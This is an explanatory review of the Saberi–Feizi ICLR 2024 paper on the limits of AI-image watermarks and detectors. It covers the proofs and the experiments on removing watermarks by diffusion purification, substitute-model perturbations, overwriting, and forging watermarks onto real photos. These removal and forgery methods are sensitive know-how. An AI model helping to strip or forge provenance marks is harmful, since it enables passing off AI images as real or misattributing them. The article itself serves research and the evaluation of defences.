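# Limits of AI-Image Watermarks and Detectors: The Feizi Group's ICLR 2024 Paper

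## What the paper tested and how detection is measured

*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* is about the software used to tell AI-generated images from photographs and other human-made pictures. Its authors, Mehrdad Saberi, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan, Keivan Rezaei, Aounon Kumar, Atoosa Chegini, Wenxiao Wang and Soheil Feizi, come from Feizi's research group at the University of Maryland. They posted a preprint in September 2023, two months after several large AI companies promised to develop ways of marking AI output, and published the final version at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

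Saberi and colleagues report four results. For watermarks that change an image only slightly, they prove that a detector must miss many watermarks, raise many false alarms, or both once an attacker adds random noise to the images and removes it with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise step by step). Their experiments show that this treatment removes such watermarks. It mostly fails on watermarks that change an image a lot, so for these they train a classifier to stand in for the detector and use it to find small alterations that fool the real one. They also forge watermarks by blending watermarked noise into real images. Finally, they show that the more noise a detector that doesn't rely on watermarks has to tolerate, the lower the limit on how well it can separate real images from fake ones.

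Four of the seven researchers had already studied the same question for AI-written text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) cut one text watermark's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% by repeatedly paraphrasing passages.

### Watermarks and classifiers

A watermark needs the cooperation of whoever runs the image generator. The operator chooses a key, which is a secret pattern or string of bits, and hides it in every image the generator produces. A detector later compares what it finds in an image with the key and scores how closely they match. It reports a watermark if the score reaches a threshold that the operator has set.

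Many schemes hide a string of bits, the key, in an image. They are usually scored by bit accuracy, which Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) define in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* as the share of the key's bits that the decoder recovers correctly. The decoder outputs bits even for an unmarked image, and about half of them will match the key by chance, so the detection threshold has to be well above one half. If the bits behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, flagging fewer than one in a thousand unmarked images requires a threshold of at least 66 matching bits for a 100-bit key. A 32-bit key requires at least 26, a much larger share, because a high share of matches by chance is more likely in a short string. For the TreeRing watermark, *Tree-Ring Watermarks* by Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) instead measures the distance between the key and the extracted pattern,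 and a small distance indicates a watermark.

A classifier-based detector is a neural network trained on many real images and many generated or manipulated ones until it gives the fakes higher scores. It uses no key, and a threshold again turns the score into a verdict. The classifiers in the Maryland experiments judged faces in video frames where software had swapped one person's face for another's. This kind of detector can be tried on an image from any source, including a generator that adds no watermark. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) call such detectors generally less reliable and add that even a correct verdict would not establish where an image came from. They built Google DeepMind's watermark, so they have an interest in the comparison, but their second point holds regardless. A watermark detector looks for only one operator's key, so an image without the mark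 may be a photograph or the output of another generator.

### Evasion error and spoofing error

A watermark detector can make two kinds of error. Evasion error is the share of watermarked images that it calls unwatermarked, and spoofing error is the share of unwatermarked images that it calls watermarked. Suppose a detector flags 92 of 100 watermarked images and 3 of 100 unwatermarked ones. Its evasion error is 8% and its spoofing error is 3%. If the operator raises the threshold and the same detector now flags 80 of the watermarked images and none of the unwatermarked ones, evasion error rises to 20% and spoofing error falls to zero. Either rate therefore means little without the other.

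The two errors are more informative together than either one alone. A detector that flagged every image would have an evasion error of 0% and a spoofing error of 100%, and one that tossed a coin would have about 50% of each. The two errors add up to 100% for any detector that ignores the image.

Evasion error and spoofing error both include the detector's mistakes on images that nobody has tampered with, even though their names suggest an attacker. Most other researchers call evasion error the "false-negative rate" and spoofing error the "false-positive rate." They call the share of watermarked images that the detector catches, 92% in the first case above, the "true-positive rate."

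### Why a high AUROC can mislead

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic), equals the chance that the detector scores a random watermarked image higher than a random unwatermarked one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector scores the unwatermarked image higher more often than not. Saberi and colleagues report most of their results as AUROCs.

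But AUROC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose that in the earlier example, five of the 100 ordinary images score higher than all 100 watermarked images, and the other 95 score lower. The watermarked image then scores higher in 9,500 of the 10,000 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95. Yet any threshold that flags fewer than five ordinary images flags no watermarked images.

Real detectors come close to this. *WaterFlow* (2025), which proposes a newer watermark, reports both measures for older ones, including RivaGAN and DwtDctSvd, two of the seven that the Maryland group tested. After one removal attack, RivaGAN still had an AUROC of 0.868, but its detector caught only 5% of the marked images at a false-positive rate of 1%. Under the same attack, DwtDctSvd had a lower AUROC, 0.773, but its detector caught 30% at the same false-positive rate. AUROC therefore ranks the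 two in the wrong order for anyone who needs to keep false alarms low.

False positives matter to operators because a platform that checks a million ordinary images at a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags 10,000 of them. *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark of watermark robustness also partly from the University of Maryland, therefore replaces AUROC with the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Gowal and colleagues calibrate to the same false-positive rate.

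Measuring rates that low directly takes many images. With 100 ordinary images, a single false alarm is already 1%, and a detector with a true rate of 3% would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. According to *WARP* (2026), a recent benchmark, measuring a rate of one in a million takes at least ten million unmarked images. *WARP* instead calculates the rate from the coin-toss assumption. Its tests of that assumption found that the bits were not perfectly independent and identically distributed, but at false-positive rates of 1% and below, the calculated and measured detection rates differed only slightly.

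### What the attacker can reach

An attack that needs the detector's source code is much less of a worry than one that needs only the image. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (2024) describes the usual three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the detector itself and can calculate which small pixel changes will erase the watermark. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the results, but can do so many times, shrinking an alteration until it is just large enough to evade detection. A no-box attacker cannot query the detector and is limited to ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression, or changes worked out on another model in the hope that they also work on the detector.

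These definitions are based on the attacker's access to the detector. Saberi and colleagues also consider access to the part of the system that adds the watermarks. Their forgery attack is black-box in that sense, because the attacker can have the system watermark an image of their choosing but never sees inside it. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, is a no-box attack. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) places it in the last of four scenarios, where the attacker knows least and has to choose the amount of noise without knowing how much is needed. Too little noise leaves the watermark in place, and too much damages the image. The substitute-model attack doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels, because the attacker never queries the detector while preparing the attack but does need a set of watermarked images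 and a set of unwatermarked ones.

### The seven watermarks

All seven watermarks in the experiments are published methods. Two of them, DwtDct and DwtDctSvd, use no neural network. Both convert the image into numbers that describe its coarse and fine patterns, then adjust selected numbers. According to *The library for creating and decoding invisible image watermarks*, the PyPI page for a software package that implements both, DwtDct hides each bit in the largest usable number of a block, while DwtDctSvd first breaks the block down further using singular value decomposition and hides the bit in the result.

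Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues designed RivaGAN, a neural network, for video in *Robust Invisible Video Watermarking with Attention* (2019). It hides 32 or 64 bits and changes no pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. In *MBRS* (2021), Jia, Fang and Zhang trained a similar pair of networks on a random mixture of real JPEG compression, simulated JPEG compression and no compression, so that the message would survive the most common way of shrinking an image file. In WatermarkDM, Zhao and colleagues put the bit string into the images used to train a generator, so that its output carries the string without any further step.

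StegaStamp hides 100 bits in an image and survives printing. Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) tested it by taking 1,890 photos of marked images on paper and on screens, and their decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly.

TreeRing, another University of Maryland design, adds its watermark before the image is generated. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and Wen and colleagues write a key, in one version a set of rings, into the frequencies of that noise. To check an image, the operator runs the generation process backwards to recover roughly the starting noise, then looks for the key.

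### Low and high perturbation

Saberi and colleagues divide the watermarks by how much each one changes an image. They measure the change in both the pixel values and the image's latent representation, a compressed description that a neural network computes.

| Watermark | Average pixel distance | Average latent distance | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 8.47 | low |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 5.47 | low |
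| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 6.67 | low |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 13.84 | low |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 118.17 | high |
| TreeRing | 117.58 | 52.81 | high |

The paper labels only StegaStamp and TreeRing "high", and its comparison doesn't include MBRS. StegaStamp's label is partly a judgement call, because its pixel distance is far closer to DwtDct's than to TreeRing's, and its latent distance is what sets it apart. The division matters because the paper's theorem meaningfully limits watermarks only when the distance is small.

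Pixel distance does not track whether a person can see the mark. TreeRing has the largest pixel distance because starting the generator from different noise can produce a noticeably different picture for the same prompt. Nobody who sees only the marked picture could tell that it contains a key, and Wen and colleagues describe the mark as "invisible to humans". Tancik and colleagues also aimed for an encoded image that looks the same as the original, though they claim only to approach that.

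Some press coverage in October 2023 confused high-perturbation watermarks with visible ones. The WIRED article *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, which the Maryland research institute TRAILS reposted, calls them "visible", and Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?* calls them "the actually visible watermarks". An excerpt from The Verge in the University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren’t the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation* wrongly applies "high perturbation" to Google's invisible SynthID mark and to metadata, the information that travels alongside the pixels in an image file. The Maryland group tested no visible marks, though a reader of the first two articles would think it had removed logos or captions from pictures. The two high-perturbation watermarks it attacked were hidden, StegaStamp's in a faint pattern across the image and TreeRing's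 in the layout of the scene.

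## What the two theorems prove

Theorem 1 concerns watermarks and Theorem 2 concerns classifier-based detectors. Both rely on the fact that random noise makes two similar images harder to tell apart, and that no later processing can restore the lost difference.

### Diffusion purification

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, built their image generator around a slide from picture to noise in 1,000 small steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. After any number of steps, the result is

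noisy image = √ᾱ · original image + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel value. The number ᾱ ("alpha bar") starts at 1, when the image is intact, and falls towards 0 as noise takes over.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and works back through all the steps. Purification starts from an existing picture, adds only some of the noise, and then removes it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed purification as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They proved that the distributions of clean and altered images get steadily closer as the noise increases, though too much noise destroys the picture's content.

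Saberi and colleagues used this defence as an attack on watermarks, since a watermark is also a faint pattern on top of a picture. They set the attack's strength with t, the fraction of the model's steps that the image goes through. In a 1,000-step model, t = 0.2 means adding 200 steps of noise and then denoising for 200 steps.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 says that after purification, every watermark detector satisfies

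evasion error + spoofing error ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√2 · √(1 − ᾱ)) )

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the unwatermarked images and the images watermarked with a particular key, and ᾱ is the value at the step where the noising stops. The Gauss error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A right-hand side near 1 means no detector can do much better than one that ignores the image. If it is near 0, the theorem allows an almost perfect detector.

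The proof starts with an image and its watermarked copy, a distance d apart. Adding noise shrinks the gap to √ᾱ · d and turns each image into a cloud of possible noisy versions, with a spread of √(1 − ᾱ) in every direction. A detector given one noisy version does best by assigning it to the cloud with the nearer centre. The total variation between the clouds is ψ(d) = erf(√ᾱ · d / (2√2 · √(1 − ᾱ))).

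The proof then moves from one pair to whole collections of images. A coupling matches the unwatermarked collection to the watermarked one with nothing left over in either. W is the smallest average distance between partners that any coupling can achieve. For any event, such as "the detector flags the image", the gap in probability between the two noisy collections is the average of the gaps within the pairs, so it cannot exceed the average of ψ(d).

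That average is still hard to work with because it depends on how the distances vary from pair to pair. But ψ is concave, meaning that it climbs steeply at first and then flattens out. By Jensen's inequality, the average of ψ(d) is therefore at most ψ(W), where W is the average distance. For example, if half of the pairs were identical and the other half were 2 apart, W would be 1. At t = 0.2, the average of ψ(d) would be about 0.43, while ψ(1) is about 0.54.

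The total variation between the noisy collections is therefore at most ψ(W). For any detector, the share of watermarked images it flags minus the share of unwatermarked images it flags equals one minus the sum of its two error rates. Since this difference cannot exceed the total variation, the two error rates must add up to at least 1 − ψ(W).

The limit for noisy images also applies to the denoised images that the attacker releases, so denoising cannot help the defender. If some detector exceeded the limit on denoised images, running the denoiser first and then that detector would exceed the limit on noisy images. That is impossible, because the limit holds for every possible detector of noisy images.

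The argument holds for any watermark and any detector, including one that has the key. It also holds for any denoiser, even one that turns every input into the same grey square, so it does not guarantee the quality of the resulting image. A better denoiser lets the attacker add more noise for the same picture quality.

### How large the bound is for real watermarks

Saberi and colleagues plot the bound for a diffusion model in which the variance of the noise added at each step rises evenly from 0.0008 to 0.012, and they call the bound's value "considerable" at realistic distances. The average distances in their own table don't support this. The figures below, which are not in the paper, come from putting its noise schedule and pixel distances into the formula and assuming 1,000 steps, which makes ᾱ about 0.681 at t = 0.2 and 0.475 at t = 0.3.

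| Watermark | Distance used for W | Least total error, t = 0.2 | Least total error, t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 0.00005 | 0.008 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | about 10⁻⁷ | 0.0005 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| TreeRing | 117.58 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

A distance of 1 would be a serious problem for the defender. But the smallest pixel distance in the table is RivaGAN's 4.19, for which the theorem guarantees a total error of only 0.2% at t = 0.2 and 5% at t = 0.3. The noise schedule that Ho and colleagues used, from 0.0001 to 0.02, is slightly noisier at these points and raises the guaranteed error to 0.4% and 9%.

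A detector that knows the exact pattern can find a faint mark under heavy noise by adding up the evidence from every number in the image. A 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers. A distance of 4.19 spread evenly over them changes each by less than 0.01, while the noise at t = 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.56. But measured along the direction of the pattern, the two clouds are about six standard deviations apart.

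An attacker would need t of about 0.58 to raise RivaGAN's guaranteed error to 0.5. Saberi and colleagues warn that t = 0.3 may already alter images too much for some uses.

The scale of the pixel values appears to weaken the bound further. The formula assumes that the distance and the noise use the same units. Ho and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1, but the distances in the Maryland table look like distances on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate image-quality measurements, by the group whose proof comes next, imply distances of about 4.2 for RivaGAN and 16.7 for StegaStamp on a 0-to-1 scale at this image size, close to the table's 4.19 and 17.40. If the table does use that scale, every distance should double before it goes into the formula. RivaGAN's guaranteed error would then be about 10⁻⁹ at t = 0.2 and 0.00007 at t = 0.3.

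Saberi and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that W may be smaller than the distances in their table. The table gives the average distance between each image and its own watermarked copy, but the optimal coupling may match an image with another image's copy. They used the paired distance because W takes a lot of computation. The true bound could therefore be higher than these figures, but for it to guarantee a total error of 0.5 at t = 0.2, RivaGAN's W would have to be below about 0.92, less than a quarter of the paired distance, even on the more favourable pixel scale.

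If a watermark adds the same pattern to every image, the averages of the watermarked and clean collections differ by exactly the length of that pattern, so no coupling of the two can have a smaller average distance. A watermark that adapts its pattern to each image leaves some room for the distance to be smaller than the average pattern length, though nobody has measured how much smaller it is for RivaGAN.

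W is also uncertain for TreeRing. The paired distance compares two different pictures, and some other unmarked picture might lie much closer to the marked one, so W might be much smaller than that distance. The paper says the bound becomes "vacuous" for high-perturbation watermarks because W becomes large. But the paired distance is only an upper limit on W and can't show that W is large, so the size of the bound for TreeRing is unknown.

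The attack is still strong in practice. It damages the published detectors far more than Theorem 1 requires, so the theorem does not explain most of the damage. Nor does it rule out a better detector for the same watermarks.

### A parallel guarantee

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that designed WatermarkDM) had posted a similar proof a few months earlier, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023). Their attack converts the image into an embedding, which may be a neural network's compressed description or the pixels themselves, adds Gaussian noise of size σ, and regenerates an image from the result.

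They assume that the watermark moves each image by at most a distance Δ. A second quantity, L, is the factor by which the embedding stretches or shrinks that movement, and it equals 1 when the embedding is the pixels themselves. After the attack, any detector with spoofing error e₁ has an evasion error of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − e₁) − LΔ/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The proof borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much noise hides one person's data in a published statistic. Here, the noise has to hide whether the image carried a mark.

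The smallest total error that Zhao and colleagues' formula allows is 1 − erf(LΔ / (2√2 · σ)). With L = 1 and the noise expressed in the same units, this is the Maryland bound with Δ in place of W. Saberi and colleagues need only the average distance under the best coupling, whereas Zhao and colleagues need a limit on the distance that holds for every image.

Zhao and colleagues derive a separate minimum miss rate for each spoofing error, which matters because operators keep false alarms rare. For a watermark that moves every image by 4.19, with the noise of t = 0.3 and the more favourable pixel scale, the Maryland formula guarantees only a total error of at least about 5%. Zhao and colleagues' formula shows that a detector with a spoofing error of 0.1% must miss at least 18% of the watermarked images. On the −1-to-1 scale, this minimum too drops to almost nothing.

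Zhao and colleagues illustrate their guarantee for DwtDctSvd with σ set to 1.16 times Δ, where the total error must be at least 0.67. Their image-quality measurements imply a Δ of about 4.8 for a 256 × 256 picture, which would put σ near 5.5, far above the 0.10 to 0.57 they list for their diffusion attack. At those lower settings, the guarantee would reach 0.67 only if the embedding shrank the mark to about a tenth of its length. They report that neural embeddings shrink existing watermarks substantially, but concede that a designer could make a mark that resists this. Such a mark would still be vulnerable to noise added directly to the pixels.

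They also prove a result about picture quality, which the Maryland theorem does not cover. If a denoiser can usually bring a noisy unwatermarked image to within some distance of the original, it can also bring the noisy watermarked version to within the same distance of the unwatermarked original, with a somewhat higher chance of failure. For example, if the noise level equals the length of the watermark in the embedding and the denoiser fails on one unwatermarked image in 10,000, then by their simplified formula it fails on at most about 2.7% of watermarked images.

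### Detecting the purification instead

Even a large bound would leave the defender the option of detecting the purification itself. In Theorem 1, spoofing error means the share of *purified* unwatermarked images that the detector flags, but most real photographs on a platform have never been through a purifier. A detector could ignore watermarks and flag every image with traces of purification. If it worked perfectly, it would catch every attacked image and its spoofing error would be 100%, so the two errors would add up to 1, as the theorem allows. Yet it might almost never flag an ordinary photograph. The guarantee by Zhao and colleagues has the same gap, since they too count false alarms on images that have been through the attack.

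Such detectors work well in the laboratory. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a separate neural network to recognise the output of each of six removal attacks. With thresholds set for a false-positive rate of about 1%, every network detected at least 99% of the attacked images. The network for the diffusion attack by Zhao and colleagues detected 99.8%, even though that attack had removed the newer cryptographic watermark used in this test from only 2 of 186 images.

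The networks might simply recognise any image that has passed through a generative model. To check this, Goonatilake and Ateniese ran unattacked images through a light version of the same diffusion process, and the network wrongly flagged 82 of 2,975. They did not test harmless processing at full strength. Ordinary recompression also hides some traces. Strong JPEG compression cut the detection rate for a different attack, UnMarker, to about 75% at the same false-positive rate.

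*RemTraceNet* (2026), another detector of removal traces, has a similar restriction. It detects the traces of a specified attack, and its experiments do not test whether it can distinguish malicious removal from every kind of innocent editing. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026), a study of removal by diffusion-based editing, offers evidence against removal traces, reporting no obvious consistent artefacts in the attacked images. The trained networks are better evidence of whether removal leaves traces, because they can detect traces that are not obvious.

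Goonatilake and Ateniese prove, under idealised assumptions, that an attacker who removes a watermark can match the distribution of clean images exactly by keeping the picture's content and redrawing its fine detail as it would appear in an unmarked image. If purification likewise left the distribution of real photographs unchanged, the gap in Theorem 1 would close.

A trace is also weaker evidence than a watermark. It suggests that somebody processed the image, but a real photograph cleaned up with a diffusion-based tool might carry the same trace. When the bound in Theorem 1 is large, no detector can reliably distinguish that photograph from a purified AI image.

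### Theorem 2: tolerance to noise against accuracy

Theorem 2 compares real images with fake ones directly. It applies to detectors that turn an image into a list of features and then classify the image from those features. Saberi and colleagues call a detector (σ, α)-robust if adding random noise of size σ to the features leaves its classification of a real or fake image unchanged with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.01, the noise may change the classification at most 1% of the time.

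For Gaussian noise, let ψ = erf(W / (2√2 · σ)), where W is now the Wasserstein distance between the features of real and fake images. The theorem says

AUROC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2) / (1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²) / (2(1 − α))

The proof begins with the same argument as Theorem 1. Noise makes the two sets of features overlap, so the total variation distance between them is at most ψ. On noisy features, the true-positive rate can therefore exceed the false-positive rate by at most ψ at any threshold, which limits the area under the curve to ½ + ψ − ψ²/2. A robust detector gives nearly the same results with and without noise, so its AUROC on clean images can't be much higher than on noisy ones, and the terms with α account for the difference.

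With α = 0.01, the formula gives these limits:

| Distance between real and fake features | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| W = 0 | 0.515 |
| W = 0.5σ | 0.69 |
| W = σ | 0.83 |
| W = 2σ | 0.97 |
| W = 3σ | no limit |

Once W exceeds about 2.57σ, the formula gives a value above 1 and no longer limits AUROC. The limit is also sensitive to α. If the verdict may flip 10% of the time, the limit is almost exactly 1 even at W = σ.

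The last part of the proof assumes that the detector is robust at every threshold, because AUROC covers all of them. This assumption is demanding because at a very high threshold, only a few images score just above the threshold, and a little noise can easily push them below it.

If better generators bring the features of fake images closer to those of real ones, W falls and the limit tightens for any fixed amount of noise. The designer then has to accept a detector that is less accurate or tolerates less noise. Once the two sets of features have the same distribution, the detector can do no better than chance.

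Even when W is small, a detector can be perfectly accurate on images to which nobody has added noise. Low-perturbation watermarks, for example, change images only slightly, yet their detectors find them easily in intact files. Theorem 2 does not limit a detector that tolerates hardly any noise, as long as W is above zero, but such a detector would be a poor choice against an attacker.

W also depends on the features. Two sets of images may nearly coincide in one network's features and lie far apart in another's, so a limit on one detector may not apply to others. The theorem gives neither a value of W for any actual generator nor the amount of noise a useful detector must withstand. Saberi and colleagues show that small changes to the pixels can move the features a long way, which is a reason to want a large σ. But they chose those changes deliberately, while the theorem defines robustness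 in terms of random noise.

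## What the experiments found

The minimum error that Theorem 1 guarantees is close to zero for the watermarks that Saberi and colleagues tested, so the evidence against those watermarks comes mostly from attacks that worked in practice. The paper reports three such attacks and an experiment on face-swap classifiers. Other groups have since repeated or extended much of this work, often with more images and stricter measures.

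### Removal by purification

For the first attack, Saberi and colleagues took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, and made a watermarked copy of each. TreeRing can mark only images it generates, so for that method they generated images from captions naming ImageNet's categories. They then purified the marked and unmarked images and measured how well each detector could still tell them apart.

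| Watermark | AUROC at t = 0.1 | AUROC at t = 0.2 | AUROC at t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| DwtDctSvd | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| RivaGAN | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| MBRS | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| WatermarkDM | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| StegaStamp | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| TreeRing | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

With 100 images of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so DwtDct's 0.54 is indistinguishable from guessing. StegaStamp and TreeRing, the two high-perturbation watermarks, survived t = 0.2 almost intact.

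Saberi and colleagues conclude that the further a watermark moves an image, the better it resists purification. The contrast between the high- and low-perturbation watermarks fits that conclusion, but distance can't be the only factor, because RivaGAN moves images the least of all and still scored somewhat higher than DwtDct and DwtDctSvd.

The researchers also tried to recover the lost watermarks by blurring the attacked images, compressing them or purifying them again. After an attack at t = 0.2, none of these treatments raised any of the first five watermarks above 0.64.

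The paper's own quality measurements suggest that purification makes more than the "minimal changes to images" described in the abstract. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares two images pixel by pixel and is higher when they are closer. At t = 0.2, it was about 26 decibels (dB) for six watermarks and 28 dB for TreeRing. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, was between 0.72 and 0.75 for the same six.

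A PSNR of 26 dB means pixel values typically changed by about 5% of their full range. Over a 256 × 256 colour image, this adds up to a distance of about 22, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the paper's watermark distances use that scale, as they appear to, the attack changed the image about five times as much as RivaGAN's watermark had, and more than StegaStamp's had.

PSNR can overstate the visible damage, because it falls when a diffusion model redraws grass or hair, even if the new version looks just as natural. Saberi and colleagues print examples but report no test with human viewers. *InvisMark* (2024), which proposes another watermark, describes attacked images at about 25 dB as significantly degraded and claims robustness only against attacks that leave PSNR above 30 dB. A watermark's designers have an interest in setting the threshold there, but a change that lowers PSNR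 to 26 dB is hard to call minimal by any pixel measure.

The phrase is easier to defend at t = 0.1, where PSNR was about 30 dB. Even this weaker attack worked against DwtDct, DwtDctSvd and, to a lesser extent, RivaGAN, but WatermarkDM and MBRS remained largely detectable.

TreeRing's high AUROC was a poor guide to its performance at a strict threshold. In *WAVES*, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the average detection rate after a similar attack was 94% for StegaStamp, 61% for TreeRing and 0.1% for Stable Signature, a watermark built into the last stage of an image generator. *WAVES* also used different images and a diffusion model that works on compressed descriptions of images, so the stricter measure may not account for the whole difference.

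### The substitute model

For the second attack, Saberi and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier to stand in for the real detector, using 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 unwatermarked images. It distinguished the two with more than 99.8% accuracy. They then calculated small pixel changes that would reverse the classifier's output, and these changes often reversed the real detector's output too.

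The researchers capped how much any pixel value could change. With a cap of 2/255, or two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, TreeRing's AUROC fell to 0.14. StegaStamp was unaffected at 4/255 and fell to the level of guessing only at 12/255.

These caps allow very different amounts of damage. A change of at most 2/255 keeps PSNR above 42 dB, so the attack on TreeRing altered the images far less than purification did. A cap of 12/255 allows PSNR to fall as low as 26.5 dB, and Saberi and colleagues acknowledge that the changes may be visible.

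The AUROC of 0.14 is lower than the 0.5 that a detector would score if it had lost the watermark completely, because the researchers altered both sets of images. They pushed watermarked images towards "unwatermarked" and unwatermarked ones towards "watermarked", until the detector usually ranked them the wrong way round. The figure therefore combines removal with attempted forgery and is not an evasion error. Someone who knew that every image had been attacked could reverse the detector's verdicts, but this would not work for a platform, which receives mostly untouched images.

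Blurring and compression did little to restore TreeRing's watermark. Purification was a much better defence than either in the second experiment, though it had been the attack in the first. The table gives AUROCs after the second experiment's attack, with and without purification at t = 0.2.

| Largest pixel change | TreeRing | TreeRing, then purified | StegaStamp | StegaStamp, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
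| 4/255 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 8/255 | 0.002 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 12/255 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Purification removes much of the attacker's pattern while leaving most of TreeRing's watermark in place. But an attacker can overcome this by raising the cap to 8/255, which still keeps PSNR above 30 dB. For StegaStamp, purification does more harm than good at the two smaller caps because it also weakens the watermark.

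How practical the attack is depends on where the unwatermarked training images come from. A company that watermarks everything its generator produces won't supply any. Saberi and colleagues report that real photographs from ImageNet worked just as well for TreeRing, but they give no figures. *WAVES*, by contrast, found that its attack removed TreeRing's watermark when both training sets came from the same generator, but failed completely when the unwatermarked images were real photographs. The classifier had probably learned to distinguish photographs from generated pictures and ignored the watermark.

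The benchmark also found that if a company gives each user a different hidden message, an attacker can train the substitute on two users' images, without any unwatermarked ones. This version of the attack cut TreeRing's average detection rate to 49% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. By the benchmark's combined quality score, it damaged the pictures less than half as much as a single round of diffusion.

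StegaStamp and Stable Signature resisted every version of the substitute-model attack in *WAVES*. The StegaStamp finding doesn't contradict the Maryland result, since *WAVES* tested perturbations only up to 8/255.

Saberi and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark needs "resistance to naive classification". Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) designed one with that property in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. Like TreeRing, it hides its signal in the starting noise, but it sets the signs of the noise values with a code that looks random to anyone without the key, whereas TreeRing writes a fixed pattern. An image classifier failed to learn to recognise it, though the same classifier quickly learned to recognise every other watermark they tried. The design's cryptographic proof requires larger parameters than their experiments used, so they advise against relying on this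 version where undetectability is critical.

### Writing over a watermark

StegaStamp resisted the substitute model better than TreeRing and had the best record in *WAVES*. It did much worse against the simpler attack of adding a second watermark on top of the first. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) tested this attack on eight watermarks with two sets of 500 images. For most watermarks added to a finished picture, applying the same watermarking method again with a different message did the most damage.

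On one of the image sets, the attack cut StegaStamp's detection rate to 22% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A diffusion attack that did no more damage to the images left the detection rate at 98%. For TreeRing, the rates were 28% and 96%.

Two watermarks remained detectable even though their messages were corrupted. The detector still recognised RoSteALS in 99% of images and WAM in 86%, but it read only 75% and 71% of their bits correctly. RoSteALS hides 100 bits, so 75 matches are far more than chance would produce, but too few to recover the message, because the error correction in such schemes typically fails below about 90% bit accuracy. An operator could still tell that the image was watermarked, but not which user had made it.

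The attacker must know which watermark an image carries, so Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to identify it. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time on images like those it had trained on and 87.8% on a second set. This supports the Maryland finding that watermarks leave patterns an outsider can learn. The evidence is weaker that an outsider can tell *whether* an image is marked, because the classifier labelled about a third of the clean images in the second set as watermarked. It mislabelled 93% of the clean images from a newer generator.

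The attack also requires a working copy of the program that adds the watermark. Anyone can get one for these published methods, but a company can keep its program private.

### Forging a watermark

A second watermark can also mislead people about an image's origin, since its message usually remains readable, but that message is the attacker's own. The third Maryland attack aimed to place somebody else's watermark on a picture that their generator never made. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) argues that such forgery is more damaging than removal for anyone who relies on watermarks to establish where an image came from, and that removal tests provide no information about it.

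Saberi and colleagues had each system watermark an image of random noise, then blended the result into a real photograph. For TreeRing, they prompted the generator with "a noisy image". Enough of the watermark survived for detectors to respond to it.

The likely reason is that a decoder has to find its signal in any picture, often after compression or other damage, and the added photograph acts as another disturbance of that kind. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or isolate the signal. *InvisMark* describes a more direct version, which subtracts a picture from its watermarked copy and adds the difference to an unrelated picture. The decoder still read the hidden bits with high accuracy.

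Every watermark in the Maryland test became less reliable, both in AUROC and in detection rate at low false-positive rates. RivaGAN was the most resistant, though some forgeries of its watermark succeeded even at strict thresholds. The paper doesn't explain why RivaGAN did best, but a plausible reason is its attention mechanism. This mechanism uses a picture's content to decide where to place each bit, so a watermark laid out for random noise would be in the wrong places for a photograph.

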